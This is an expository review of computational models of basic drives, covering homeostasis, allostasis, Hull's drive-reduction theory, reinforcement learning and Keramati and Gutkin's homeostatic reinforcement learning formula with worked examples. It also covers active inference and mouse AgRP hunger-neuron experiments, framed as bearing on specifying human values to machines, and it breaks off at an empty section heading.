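# Computational Models of Basic Human Drives, and What They Mean for Specifying Human Values to Machines

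## What a drive is, and what a model of one has to explain

A drive is an internal state that pushes an animal towards a class of behaviour. Hunger pushes it towards eating, thirst towards drinking, cold towards shelter, and loneliness towards company. A computational model of a drive uses quantities and rules to describe what the body measures, how the measurement becomes an urge, and how the urge changes what the animal does. Researchers can run such a model on a computer and compare its output with how real animals behave or how their neurons fire.

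These models have also drawn interest from people who build AI systems, who face the problem of value specification. This means stating, in a form a machine can act on, what people want or ought to get. The problem would be much easier if human wants came down to one quantity that everybody tries to maximise.

The terms need, drive and motivation overlap. A need is a present or predicted deficit, such as too little water in the blood. A drive is the internal state that goes with the need. Motivation is the push towards a particular available goal, such as a glass of water on the table. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) draw similar distinctions in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, treating need as a deviation from the body's best state and drive as the process that connects the need to behaviour.

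### The thermostat and its limits

Homeostasis means keeping a bodily quantity, such as temperature or blood salt, within the range needed for life. The idea goes back to the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who wrote about the constancy of the body's internal environment. Walter Cannon later coined the term.

The usual illustration is a household thermostat. In Nikolaou and Crombag's textbook chapter *Motivated behaviour*, the thermostat is set to 21°C and the room is at 18°C. The thermostat compares the two temperatures and switches on the boiler, which heats the room to 21°C and then switches off. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the action removes the reason for it. (In positive feedback, the response amplifies the change that set it off.) *Homeostatic medicine* lists four parts of a negative feedback system: a variable to control, a sensor that monitors it, a comparator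 that checks the reading against a specified value (the set point), and an effector that acts to reduce the difference.

Human body temperature works in a broadly similar way, with a target range of 36.5 to 37.5°C. Some of the effectors are physiological, such as shivering, sweating, and the narrowing of blood vessels near the skin. Others are behavioural, such as putting on a jacket, which serves the same function as the boiler. Because behaviour can be an effector, a theory of regulation can also help explain motivation.

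The thermostat analogy is weak at the set point. Nobody chooses a set point for an animal the way a householder chooses one for a thermostat, and a quantity can hold steady without a stored target. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* argues this for blood calcium and glucose. The supposed targets also change, since blood pressure, insulin secretion and body temperature all vary regularly through the day, as *Biological Prescience* points out.

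A thermostat also acts only after an error occurs, while animals often act beforehand. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, always after the same distinctive cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature, and on the first day the animals cooled markedly. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to start warming before the ethanol took effect.

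This kind of regulation is called allostasis, a term Sterling and Eyer proposed in 1988. It covers both acting ahead of a predicted disturbance, as the ethanol animals did, and changing the target to suit the circumstances. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* illustrates the second with an animal that expects to meet an enemy and shifts its hormones and heart rate away from their resting set points to prepare for a fight. Sterling has argued that allostasis should replace homeostasis altogether, because set points are not constant and most regulation does not work by correcting disturbances after they happen. According to *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*, his critics reply that Bernard and Cannon never claimed set points were constant. Hardly anyone disputes that animals anticipate disturbances, so a model of a drive has to produce this anticipation, whether its builders call it allostasis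 or homeostasis.

### The hypothalamus

Much of the machinery behind basic drives is in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. According to *From identity to function* (Littleton, Tadross and Yeo, 2025), it helps regulate feeding, energy expenditure, thirst, body temperature, sleep, daily rhythms, puberty and mood, among other things. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* distinguishes 452 cell types using genetic readings from 433,369 human cells.

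Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of rats through an electrode and found that their behaviour depended on what else was in the cage. They ate if there was food, drank if there was water, fought if there was a strange male, and mated if there was a receptive female, so the electrode was not turning on hunger in particular. Physiologists had hoped for a simpler account. Damage to the lateral hypothalamus made animals eat less and lose weight, while damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus made them eat more and gain it, which in the 1950s suggested that the first was a "start eating" centre and the second a "stop eating" centre.

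### Drive-reduction theory and what damaged it

In 1943, the American psychologist Clark Hull published his drive-reduction theory, an ambitious attempt to base psychology on homeostasis. Hull held that a departure from balance creates a drive, and that whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. In his view, food makes a hungry rat repeat what it just did only because the food relieves its hunger. The theory had the great merit of defining reward, and it dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s.

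Saccharin was an early problem for explaining reward as the relief of hunger. It tastes sweet, provides no nutrition and passes through the body chemically unchanged, yet rats prefer it to water and will learn a task to get it. Sheffield and Roby argued in 1950 that saccharin was a reward that relieved no hunger. *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* recounts later work in which rats pressed a bar for saccharin at similar rates whether or not they had gone without food.

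The argument is good but not conclusive. Valenstein and Weber, in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*, objected that a substance can lack calories and still act on the body. They gave rats a dose of insulin, which lowers blood sugar, large enough to kill about half of untreated animals. Glucose protected the rats, but more died with saccharin than with plain water. Saccharin therefore does act on the body, but this effect does little to support Hull, since a substance that makes low blood sugar more dangerous is unlikely to relieve hunger. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) give a better reason for caution in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*. They report that taste alone creates a preference but is a much weaker reward, and that animals do not work harder for it over time as they do for sugar, so nutrition evidently contributes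 to the reward.

The opposite experiment delivers nutrition without taste. Garvin Holman did this in 1968 by letting rats press a bar to send liquid food straight into their stomachs. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) recounts that a few rats did feed themselves this way, but they licked and gnawed the bar as if eating it. When Holman used a retractable bar that left little to lick, the rats did not press. They did press when he paired the food with a taste of saccharin too dilute to make them press by itself.

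Later results complicate this picture but do not support Hull. Sclafani's own laboratory found that rats with unlimited chow, and so no energy deficit, learned to choose a flavour 96 per cent of the time after it had been paired with infusions of carbohydrate into the stomach. Hungry mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a form of glucose that the body cannot burn, but not one paired with fructose, which it can. So the gut does seem to send its own reward signal, but the signal depends on detecting certain molecules, not on repairing an energy shortage.

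Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes two further findings. Dogs that received their full daily calories through a vein still ate their customary meals and grew obese, so removing the need did not remove the behaviour. And rats would work to switch on the same electrodes that made them eat, drink or mate. The second finding contradicts Hull's theory, under which a stimulus that increases a drive should be a punishment.

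Berridge, building on work by Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates, argues instead that bodily states work mainly by raising the value of the relevant goal. Hunger makes food, and signs of food, more attractive. A rat does not eat more in a place where it has merely been hungry, but a signal that used to come with food can make it eat even when it is full. Berridge accepts that intense hunger is unpleasant, but argues that escape from unpleasantness explains less of behaviour than Hull supposed.

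### Learning from reward

Hull's theory also gave no good account of how someone could learn to be motivated by money, or by a light that predicts food, since neither reduces a drive. Reinforcement learning, a body of theory that psychologists and computer scientists developed together, provides that account.

In reinforcement learning an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns this number to each situation or outcome. The agent tries to make the total as large as it can, but later rewards count for less: each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise is then

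r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now.

The agent cannot see the future, so it keeps an estimate, usually written V, of how much reward to expect. After each trial it corrects V by adding a fraction of the reward prediction error, which in the simplest case is the reward received minus the reward expected, R − V. Suppose a bell precedes a drop of juice worth 1, and the fraction is 0.2. On the first trial the agent expects nothing, so the error is 1 and V rises to 0.2. On the second, the error is 0.8 and V rises to 0.36. Over many trials V approaches 1, the error approaches zero, and learning effectively stops.

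A more powerful version, temporal-difference learning, also compares predictions from one moment to the next. The error becomes r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation), so a situation, such as seeing a light or holding a banknote, can gain value just by leading to another good one.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how researchers linked the theory to brain activity. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague published recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine. Most of the cells (55 to 80 per cent) fired more at an unexpected reward, or at a cue that predicted one. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it fell when that reward did not arrive. This pattern matches a prediction error, and other laboratories have since found it in several species.

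When Berridge and colleagues removed nearly all the dopamine from rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food but still showed the facial reactions that go with enjoying sweetness. The evidence does not support the claim, often made in popular accounts, that dopamine is a pleasure chemical.

The prediction-error account also has problems. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to link a short tone with sugar water. Mice that had a minute between trials needed about 94 pairings to learn, while mice that had ten minutes needed about 9. Total training time was the same, which contradicts the standard assumption that more pairings in an hour mean more learning. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which each reward triggers learning about what came before it. However, the dispute is about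 how animals learn from rewards, and both sides assume that sugar water is a reward.

### The reward paradox

A chess program has a simple objective. Its programmer sets the reward to 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. Playing well is very hard, but this definition of success is short and complete, and it does not change when the player is tired. A program can work out the value of a bishop or a safe king for itself, and temporal-difference learning helped programs reach master level decades ago.

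Reinforcement learning theory describes how reward shapes behaviour but doesn't explain what makes anything rewarding. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox. Nobody scores an animal's behaviour in the wild, and the animal has no obvious channel for receiving a score apart from its ordinary senses. The taste of an apple is a sensation, and something in the animal has to turn it into a value. That value also varies. A hamburger is worth more to a hungry person than to a full one, less to someone nervous before an exam, and perhaps nothing to a vegetarian. Keramati and Gutkin describe the difficulty as circular, because animals are said to seek reward while reward is defined as whatever they seek.

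Evolution supplies part of an answer, since natural selection favours animals whose rewards lead them to survive and breed. But an animal deciding whether to eat a berry cannot count its future descendants. It needs a signal it can compute at that moment, and evolutionary theory does not specify which one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that a better basis for reward is the body's need to keep its essential variables within viable bounds. Keramati and Gutkin turned that idea into an equation that defines reward as movement towards those variables' set points, which revives Hull's proposal and adds a learning theory to it.

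### Drives with and without a deficit

This kind of answer suits some drives better than others. Hunger, thirst and the need for warmth are homeostatic drives, meaning that each involves a bodily quantity that can run short and that the behaviour restores. A non-homeostatic drive has no known deficit that satisfying it repairs, so a later discovery could move a drive from one group to the other. Juechems and Summerfield mention a kitten chasing a piece of string and a commuter finishing a crossword, and it is hard to identify a bodily deficit that either activity repairs.

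Behaviours can't be neatly divided into homeostatic and non-homeostatic ones either, because even eating, the standard example of a homeostatic behaviour, can happen without a shortage. Nikolaou and Crombag describe rats that learned to associate a tone with food. After the rats had eaten until they stopped on their own, the tone made them start eating again. Preschool children did much the same in response to lights and music that had earlier come with their favourite snacks.

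### Five tests for a model

Saying that people have a "drive for status" is much easier than explaining what that drive consists of. A model of any drive, homeostatic or not, should answer five questions.

1. What does the system measure? For a thermostat it is air temperature. For hunger the candidates include blood glucose and body fat, and for play there is no agreed candidate at all.
2. What is the target? It may be a fixed set point, a range, or a value that moves with the time of day. Some drives may have none.
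3. How does the signal change behaviour? A thermostat has one wire to one boiler. An animal must turn a shortage into a search through a world that it has to learn about, and the model should say whether the signal acts as a goad, as a reward, or by making certain goals more attractive.
4. How does the drive compete with others? Drives are not independent. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* reports that dogs, hens and rats eat less when they are short of water, and that dogs and rats drink less when they are short of food. A model of hunger alone will get a thirsty animal wrong.
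5. What did the model predict before the data came in? A formula with a few adjustable numbers can fit a great many curves after the fact, so a prediction that could have failed deserves more weight than a good fit. Hull's theory did make one of these, about the electrodes, and it failed.

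## One formula for all drives: homeostatic reinforcement learning

Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) introduced homeostatic reinforcement learning, which uses a single equation for all drives that have a set point. Their 2014 paper added simulations of animal experiments. The theory gives Hull's drive a numerical value, and a reinforcement learning algorithm learns which actions reduce it.

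Imagine a space with one axis for each regulated quantity, such as blood glucose, body temperature and the saltiness of the blood. The body's present state, H, is a point in this space, and the set points together form another point, H*. The drive, D, measures how far apart the two points are:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

To calculate it, take the gap on each axis, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. The numbers n and m are free parameters, which modellers choose to fit behaviour. With n = m = 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida and colleagues have it. (The 2014 paper gives n = m = 1 for this case, which is a slip, since that setting just adds up the gaps.)

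An outcome such as a mouthful of food moves the body from H to H + K, where K lists what the outcome adds on each axis. The reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

### A worked example

With n = 4 and m = 2, D is the square of the food deficit if hunger is the only need. If the animal is also thirsty, D is the square root of the sum of the two deficits' fourth powers.

| Event | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
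|---|---|---|---|
| First unit of food (deficit 3 to 2) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Second unit (2 to 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Third unit (1 to 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One unit too many | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| First unit of food, with a water deficit of 3 as well | 12.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

Keramati and Gutkin point to four patterns in animal behaviour that the formula reproduces when n > m > 1. First, larger portions are more rewarding, and second, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. The evidence for both comes from experiments in which a rat must press a lever more times for each successive portion. Rats keep pressing for longer when they are hungrier or the portions are larger. Third, one need can suppress behaviour that serves another. Hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, for instance, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Fourth, animals are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain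 payoff to a gamble with the same average payoff.

Each effect follows from the equation. With a single deficit x and a portion k, the reward is xᵖ − (x − k)ᵖ, where p = n/m. A larger portion leaves a smaller deficit, so the reward grows with portion size until the animal reaches its set point. When n is greater than m, p is greater than 1, and the drive curve gets steeper further from the set point. The same portion then removes more drive from a hungrier animal, and each additional unit brings less reward than the one before.

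Diminishing returns of this kind produce risk aversion. At a deficit of 3, two units for certain are worth 8. A coin toss between one unit, worth 5, and three units, worth 9, is worth 7 on average. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learned to prefer the steadier of two compartments that supplied the same amount of energy on average.

Competition between needs depends on m being greater than 1. A root compresses large totals, so when thirst has already made the total large, removing some hunger changes the root less. Straight-line distance fails here in an instructive way. It does produce competition, but to an animal with no other need every unit of food is worth exactly 1, whether the animal is starving or nearly full. (The 2011 paper prints the condition with m greater than n, which would make food less rewarding to a hungrier animal.)

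Researchers had documented all four patterns before Keramati and Gutkin chose their inequality, so the formula did not predict them. Unlike simpler models, though, it does predict that a portion's value falls once the portion exceeds the deficit. In *Reward Bases*, a linear rival, each type of reward has a weight that can be set in proportion to the distance from its set point, so a portion twice as large is always worth twice as much. Keramati and Gutkin show that a linear rule of this sort approximates their own for small portions, but the two diverge for large ones. At a deficit of 3, portions of 1, 3, 5 and 7 units are worth 5, 9, 5 and −7 under the formula, while under a linear rule the value keeps rising. A fair test would need portions that the animal must finish.

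### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

The theory's central result is that an agent that collects as much discounted reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points. Suppose that time runs continuously and that reward is the rate at which drive falls, r(t) = −dD/dt. Let V be the total discounted reward from now on, and J the total discounted drive:

V = ∫ γᵗ r(t) dt  and  J = ∫ γᵗ D(t) dt, both from t = 0 to infinity

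Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, link the two through integration by parts, which moves the derivative from D onto γᵗ:

V = −∫ γᵗ (dD/dt) dt = D(0) + ln(γ) · J

The first term, D(0), is the starting drive, which later choices can't change. For any γ between 0 and 1, ln(γ) is negative (about −0.105 when γ is 0.9). So whatever maximizes V also minimizes J. The step also requires γᵗD to shrink to zero over time, which it does because bodily quantities have limits.

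Keramati and Gutkin's original proof uses separate time steps and reaches the same result. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

With γ = 1 the bracket disappears. Every intermediate drive enters the sum once as a gain and once as a loss, and the two cancel (mathematicians say that the sum telescopes). Only the start and the end matter. Here are three ways for the animal in the worked example to get from a deficit of 3 to none:

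| Path of the deficit | Rewards | Total, γ = 1 | Total, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at once: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Wait one step: 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 5, 3, 1 | 9 | 7.7 |
| Get hungrier first: 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −7, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 9 | 6.2 |

An agent that does not discount future rewards has no reason to prefer eating now to going hungry for a while and then eating. Keramati and Gutkin concluded that animals must discount the future to stay healthy, which would explain why they discount, something economists and psychologists usually take as given.

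The mathematics is right, but the conclusion is too strong. In the reviews of the 2014 paper, which *eLife* published, one reviewer objected that the argument "seems to explain a problem that only arises in the proposed formalism". The table supports the objection. If reward were the negative of the drive, instead of the change in drive, the three paths would score −5, −14 and −30 without any discounting, and eating at once would have the highest score. The reviewer thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. In their reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation.

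The same reviewer pointed out that an animal cannot recover from some deviations, since it dies if its temperature reaches 45°C. Keramati and Gutkin responded with a simulation of an agent that starts 30 units from its set point, has learned nothing yet, and moves one unit up or down at each step. A long run in one direction is unlikely by chance, and whenever the agent turns back, it returns to states where it has already learned that moving outwards is punishing. Over a million steps, it stayed within 40 units of the set point. Among 100,000 such agents, each running for 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units. But the agents did move further from the set point than they started, and an animal with a fatal limit at 35 units would have died.

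Laurencon and colleagues identify a different gap in the original theory, which assumes that the body's internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing. An agent could therefore reach its set point once and never act again. Because real bodies constantly use energy and lose water, the researchers add this drift to the model, and the proof above still holds.

### Warming up before the cold

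Hull's theory could not explain why an animal at its set point would act to move away from it. Under the new formula, this can be the best choice. Suppose a cue predicts a 2-degree drop in body temperature. An animal that does nothing will be at its set point and then 2 degrees below it. One that shivers in advance can be 1 degree above and then 1 degree below. The squared deviations add up to 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. The 2011 paper proves that, for a discount factor close to but below 1, the best advance warming is half the expected drop.

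Keramati and Gutkin used this reasoning to simulate the ethanol experiment, in which rats learned to warm up when a cue signalled the injection. On each simulated trial, the agent saw the cue and either started a warming response or did nothing. An hour later, the ethanol lowered its temperature in either case. The agent scored each choice by the discounted drive reductions over the next 24 hours. Warming up first partly offset the ethanol's cooling, so it was less punishing than doing nothing, and the agent chose it increasingly often. Averaged over 500 agents, the drop in temperature faded over the training days, as it did in the rats. When the researchers left out the ethanol, the simulated temperature rose above normal, again as in the rats.

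The rats' response weakened after four sessions with the cue alone, and their temperature fell further when the ethanol came back. Keramati and Gutkin say they set the free parameters using only the eight training days and applied the same values to the later days. That is better evidence than fitting the whole experiment, though the later results were already known.

The simulated agent, however, can only warm up or not, whereas a rat can adjust how much it warms. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis* criticises earlier versions of the theory for lacking this gradual adjustment and a mechanism for extinction (learning that a cue no longer predicts anything). Its model gives bad outcomes more weight than good ones and adds an inhibitory unit that depends on context. With these changes, it reproduced the gradual tolerance and the rapid relearning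 that follows extinction.

### Taste as a forecast

Food takes time to digest, but dopamine neurons respond to it at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the animal uses taste and other sensations to estimate how much a mouthful will change its body's state, H. The reward is D(H) − D(H + K̂), where K̂ is the estimated change, but the body's state changes by the true amount, K.

They tested this against a 1969 experiment by David McFarland. Thirsty pigeons learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for the other it sent the same amount into the stomach through a tube. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The first group switched to the yellow key, pecked faster for a while and then slowed. The second group never took it up, although the water would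 have relieved their thirst.

The simulated agents behaved the same way. In the first group, pecking rose as the agents learned what the yellow key delivered, and fell as their water level approached the set point. An ordinary reinforcement learning model explains only the rise, and an ordinary thermostat model explains only the fall. In the second group, K̂ stayed at zero, so the agents had no reward to learn from. But Keramati and Gutkin chose that value themselves, so this half of the result illustrates their assumption and does not test it.

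McFarland had also varied how the water was split between mouth and stomach, and found that the birds stopped after the same total amount whatever the split. The model reproduced this too, and this comparison is more informative because the parameters had been chosen to fit the first experiment. An agent that received half its water by each route learned to expect 0.5 units per peck instead of 1. It pecked more slowly but stopped at the same total. The model also predicts that birds will become satisfied sooner when more of the water comes by mouth.

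The estimate addresses two of the problems that damaged Hull's theory. Food that enters through a vein has no taste, so K̂ is zero and there is no reward. Saccharin tastes like sugar, so K̂ is too high and the animal is rewarded without being nourished. However, the stability proof now holds only if taste is an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the estimate may be innate or that animals may learn it by correcting their errors. Learning fits the finding of Beeler and colleagues that sweetness without calories is a weak reward that does not grow with experience. Sung and Small (2025), in *In defense of pleasure*, likewise describe animals as learning and updating food values from the physiological benefit they experience.

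Researchers disagree about which signal is the real reward. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, hold that the primary reward comes from signals after swallowing, and that earlier signals only help the animal to learn and plan. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues instead that signals from the gut change how much an animal values a flavour, but that food delivered directly to the stomach reinforces an action only if the volume is large. Keramati and Gutkin's equation is closer to the second view, because reward arrives with the taste. It could accommodate the first if K̂ included what the gut detects, but it would then no longer cleanly separate the estimate based on sensation from the bodily effect that the animal does not sense.

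Overeating is harder to accommodate. The editors at *eLife* asked how a theory of bodily stability could explain obesity and drug use, and Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding a bonus, T, to the reward for very palatable food:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

In the worked example, a palatability bonus of T = 2 per unit makes the first unit beyond the set point worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the animal eats it. The next unit is worth −3 + 2 = −1, so the animal leaves it. The simulated agents also settled above the set point when the food was palatable. This behaviour is realistic, but T rewards the animal without relieving any drive. Once a model includes T, the proof no longer guarantees that seeking reward protects the body.

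### What the formula assumes

The formula does not explain where its set points come from, so someone has to supply them. Keramati and Gutkin reply that whenever opposing processes hold a quantity steady, a modeller can describe the balance mathematically as a set point. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it leaves open whether the brain represents such a target.

The formula also adds quantities that have different units. A gap of 3 could mean three degrees of temperature or three per cent of body water, so the result depends on how the modeller scales each axis. An earlier model by George Konidaris and Andrew Barto gave each drive a priority weight that could change over time. Laurencon and colleagues leave such weights out, partly to make theoretical results easier to obtain. The drive is also the same on both sides of the set point, so one degree too hot counts as much as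 one degree too cold.

Hull's theory wrongly implied that rats would avoid switching on electrodes that made them eat. Keramati and Gutkin's formula makes the same wrong prediction, unless the current also imitates the arrival of food and so raises K̂. Their list of problems with Hull's theory includes anticipation, money and other learned rewards, and food delivered by vein, but not this one.

Another reviewer doubted that anyone could falsify the theory, and Keramati and Gutkin added five predictions. One concerns an animal pressing a lever for portions that suddenly shrink from 1 gram to 0.125 grams. A thermostat model that acts only when the body falls below a threshold predicts that the animal will switch directly from a slow, steady rate of pressing to a faster one. Keramati and Gutkin's model predicts a brief burst of pressing in between, because the animal waits as long as usual,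 gets far less than it expected and has to catch up.

### Drive as surprise

One *eLife* reviewer called the discount factor and the exponents n and m arbitrary, and argued that if modellers can choose them freely, they cannot claim that the theory shows what the best behaviour is. The reviewer wrote as the originator of the free-energy principle, which is the basis of active inference, a rival theory with no separate reward signal.

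In active inference, an organism has a model of the world that includes the states it expects to occupy, and it acts to keep its surprise low. Surprise is defined as −ln p, where p is the probability of what the organism observes. The organism cannot calculate surprise directly, so it minimises variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. According to *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026), it can do so by changing its beliefs, adjusting its model, or acting on the world to change its observations. It chooses the plan with the lowest total free energy expected over future steps.

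Keramati and Gutkin show how to translate between the two theories. Suppose that the probability p of finding a healthy member of the species in state H is proportional to e^(−D(H)). Then surprise, −ln p, equals the drive plus a constant, so reducing drive is the same as reducing surprise. In the worked example, a food deficit of 3 has a drive of 9, so it would be e⁹, or about 8,100, times less probable than no deficit. For a single need with n = 4 and m = 2, the probability distribution is a bell curve centred on the set point.

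In *The Homeostatic Logic of Reward* (2018), Morville, Friston and colleagues argue that active inference is the better theory. They say that existing applications of control theory and reinforcement learning to homeostasis rely on circular definitions, use drive functions without a principled basis, or ignore how changeable environments are. The criticism of drive functions is the most serious for Keramati and Gutkin, but active inference has a similar problem. It replaces the set points and exponents with a probability distribution over preferred states, which someone also has to specify. Counting how often each state occurs can't supply that distribution, because in a population where most people are overweight, the most common weight is not the healthiest.

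A 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues bears on the same complaints, though they do not discuss active inference by name. They require only that the drive be lowest at the best bodily state and rise steadily away from it. They cite an argument by Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019), in *Neurocomputational Theories of Homeostatic Control*, that such a function is compatible with survival curves, which show how the chance of staying alive changes with, for example, body temperature. This is a promising answer because researchers could measure the curve first and then check whether the drive function it implies predicts what animals choose.

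Their answer on changing environments is less complete. They allow the set point to move, and they point out that reinforcement learning already plans over future states. Such an agent will accept a larger deviation now in return for a smaller total later, as the body does when it runs a fever while fighting an infection. But the modeller still picks the discount factor, whereas in the reviewer's account it would follow from how unpredictable the environment is.

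Both theories also require the modeller to choose which quantities to put on the axes. Hunger, thirst and warmth have good candidates. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the equations to salt appetite, and researchers have also applied them to robots. Keramati and Gutkin call the extension to social rewards and novelty a key challenge. Yoshida and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that a financial goal could act as a set point for money. A modeller can add an axis for company or status and choose a set point, but unless someone can measure the animal's position on that axis independently of what it seeks, the formula only restates that animals seek company and status.

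## Hunger from second to second: neurons that fall silent before the first bite

Homeostatic reinforcement learning treats hunger as a distance from a set point, so some part of the brain has to compute that distance. The best-studied candidates are the AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus named after agouti-related peptide, one of the chemical messengers they release. Well-fed mice eat voraciously when researchers switch these cells on, and mice stop eating when researchers silence or destroy the cells.

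For many years, researchers generally thought these cells worked like a thermostat. When an animal goes without food, its blood contains more ghrelin, a hormone that excites AgRP neurons, and less leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases. On this account, the neurons then fire faster, the animal finds food and eats, and the neurons slow down as the meal restores the animal's nutrient and hormone levels.

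This account holds over hours. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Ramesh and colleagues (2015) recorded the electrical spikes of single AgRP neurons in mice with unlimited food. Mice eat mostly at night, so their energy deficit grows through the day. The neurons fired an average of 1.4 spikes per second in the morning and 7.6 in the afternoon.

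### What happens when food appears

The account fails on a scale of seconds. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, gave AgRP neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre in the brain. When ten mice received a pellet of chow after an overnight fast, the signal began to fall as soon as the pellet arrived, rather than fading gradually over the meal as the researchers had expected. Most of the drop took about 20 seconds, and on average 96 per cent of it occurred before the first bite.

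The drop depended on what the mouse could expect to eat. Neither a pellet-sized rubber stopper nor chow given to a full mouse had much effect. Peanut butter lowered the signal even in full mice, and in hungry mice it caused a drop of 54 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for chow. Peanut butter shut in a container, where the mice could see and smell it but not eat it, also lowered the signal, though by less. The smell alone produced a small drop that wore off within eight minutes. When the experimenters took the chow away after two minutes, the signal rose again, but over several minutes rather than seconds.

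Chen and colleagues concluded that AgRP neurons adjust in advance to the effect a meal will have. This is allostasis, like the rats' warming before the ethanol, and it fits the idea that animals value food by its predicted effects. But it creates a paradox, because stimulating AgRP neurons makes mice eat, yet the neurons normally go quiet just before eating starts.

One possible answer is that the neurons keep firing, but more slowly. In underfed mice, Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues found that firing dropped when food became available but stayed above the rate in full mice. They suggest that the drop ends the search for food and that the remaining activity keeps the mouse eating.

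Researchers also disagree about what the drop is for. In the 2015 paper, Chen and colleagues propose that it stops a mouse from foraging once it has found food. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* gives evidence that the timing of the drop helps a mouse link the surroundings of a meal to the calories that follow. In *Orexin and pupillary modulation for hunger control*, Kosar, Bracey and colleagues (2026) suggest that the drop may keep a feeding animal alert to danger. They describe the usual explanation, that it prevents overeating, as still hypothetical.

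### Stimulating the neurons before the meal

Another answer to the paradox is that AgRP neurons have an effect that lasts after they stop firing. The laboratory that made the 2015 optical recordings tested this in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016). The researchers used a laser to stimulate AgRP neurons in well-fed mice without food present, then switched the laser off and gave the mice food.

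One minute of stimulation made the mice eat more, and the effect grew with longer stimulation. After 30 to 60 minutes, they ate nearly as much as they would after a night without food. The effect persisted even when the meal came tens of minutes after the laser was turned off. Mice stimulated in this way would also press a lever many times for a pellet, so the lasting effect included a willingness to work for food as well as eat it.

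In the same test on neurons that control thirst, mice drank while the laser was on, but the researchers found no lasting effect on drinking after it went off. Keramati and Gutkin's equation treats hunger and thirst alike and includes no memory for either. These experiments suggest that hunger has a memory that lasts most of an hour and that thirst, at least at this stage of the circuit, does not.

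Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019), in *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, found that neuropeptide Y is responsible for the hunger that lasts after AgRP neurons are stimulated. These neurons also release agouti-related peptide and GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. The team blocked each of the three messengers in a different group of mice, stimulated the neurons for 15 minutes and then offered food. Only the mice without neuropeptide Y failed to eat more than usual. Restoring it in the AgRP neurons alone brought back the extra eating. In mice with normal neuropeptide Y, the lasting hunger built up over about four minutes and faded over about 47 minutes.

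The researchers also switched the laser on and off every two minutes with food always present. Normal mice ate as much with the laser off as with it on, while mice without neuropeptide Y stopped eating within seconds of the laser going off. This is strong evidence for a chemical memory, though hunger does not depend on it entirely. Mice born without neuropeptide Y eat and weigh about as much as normal mice, so other mechanisms can evidently compensate.

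### Is the signal unpleasant?

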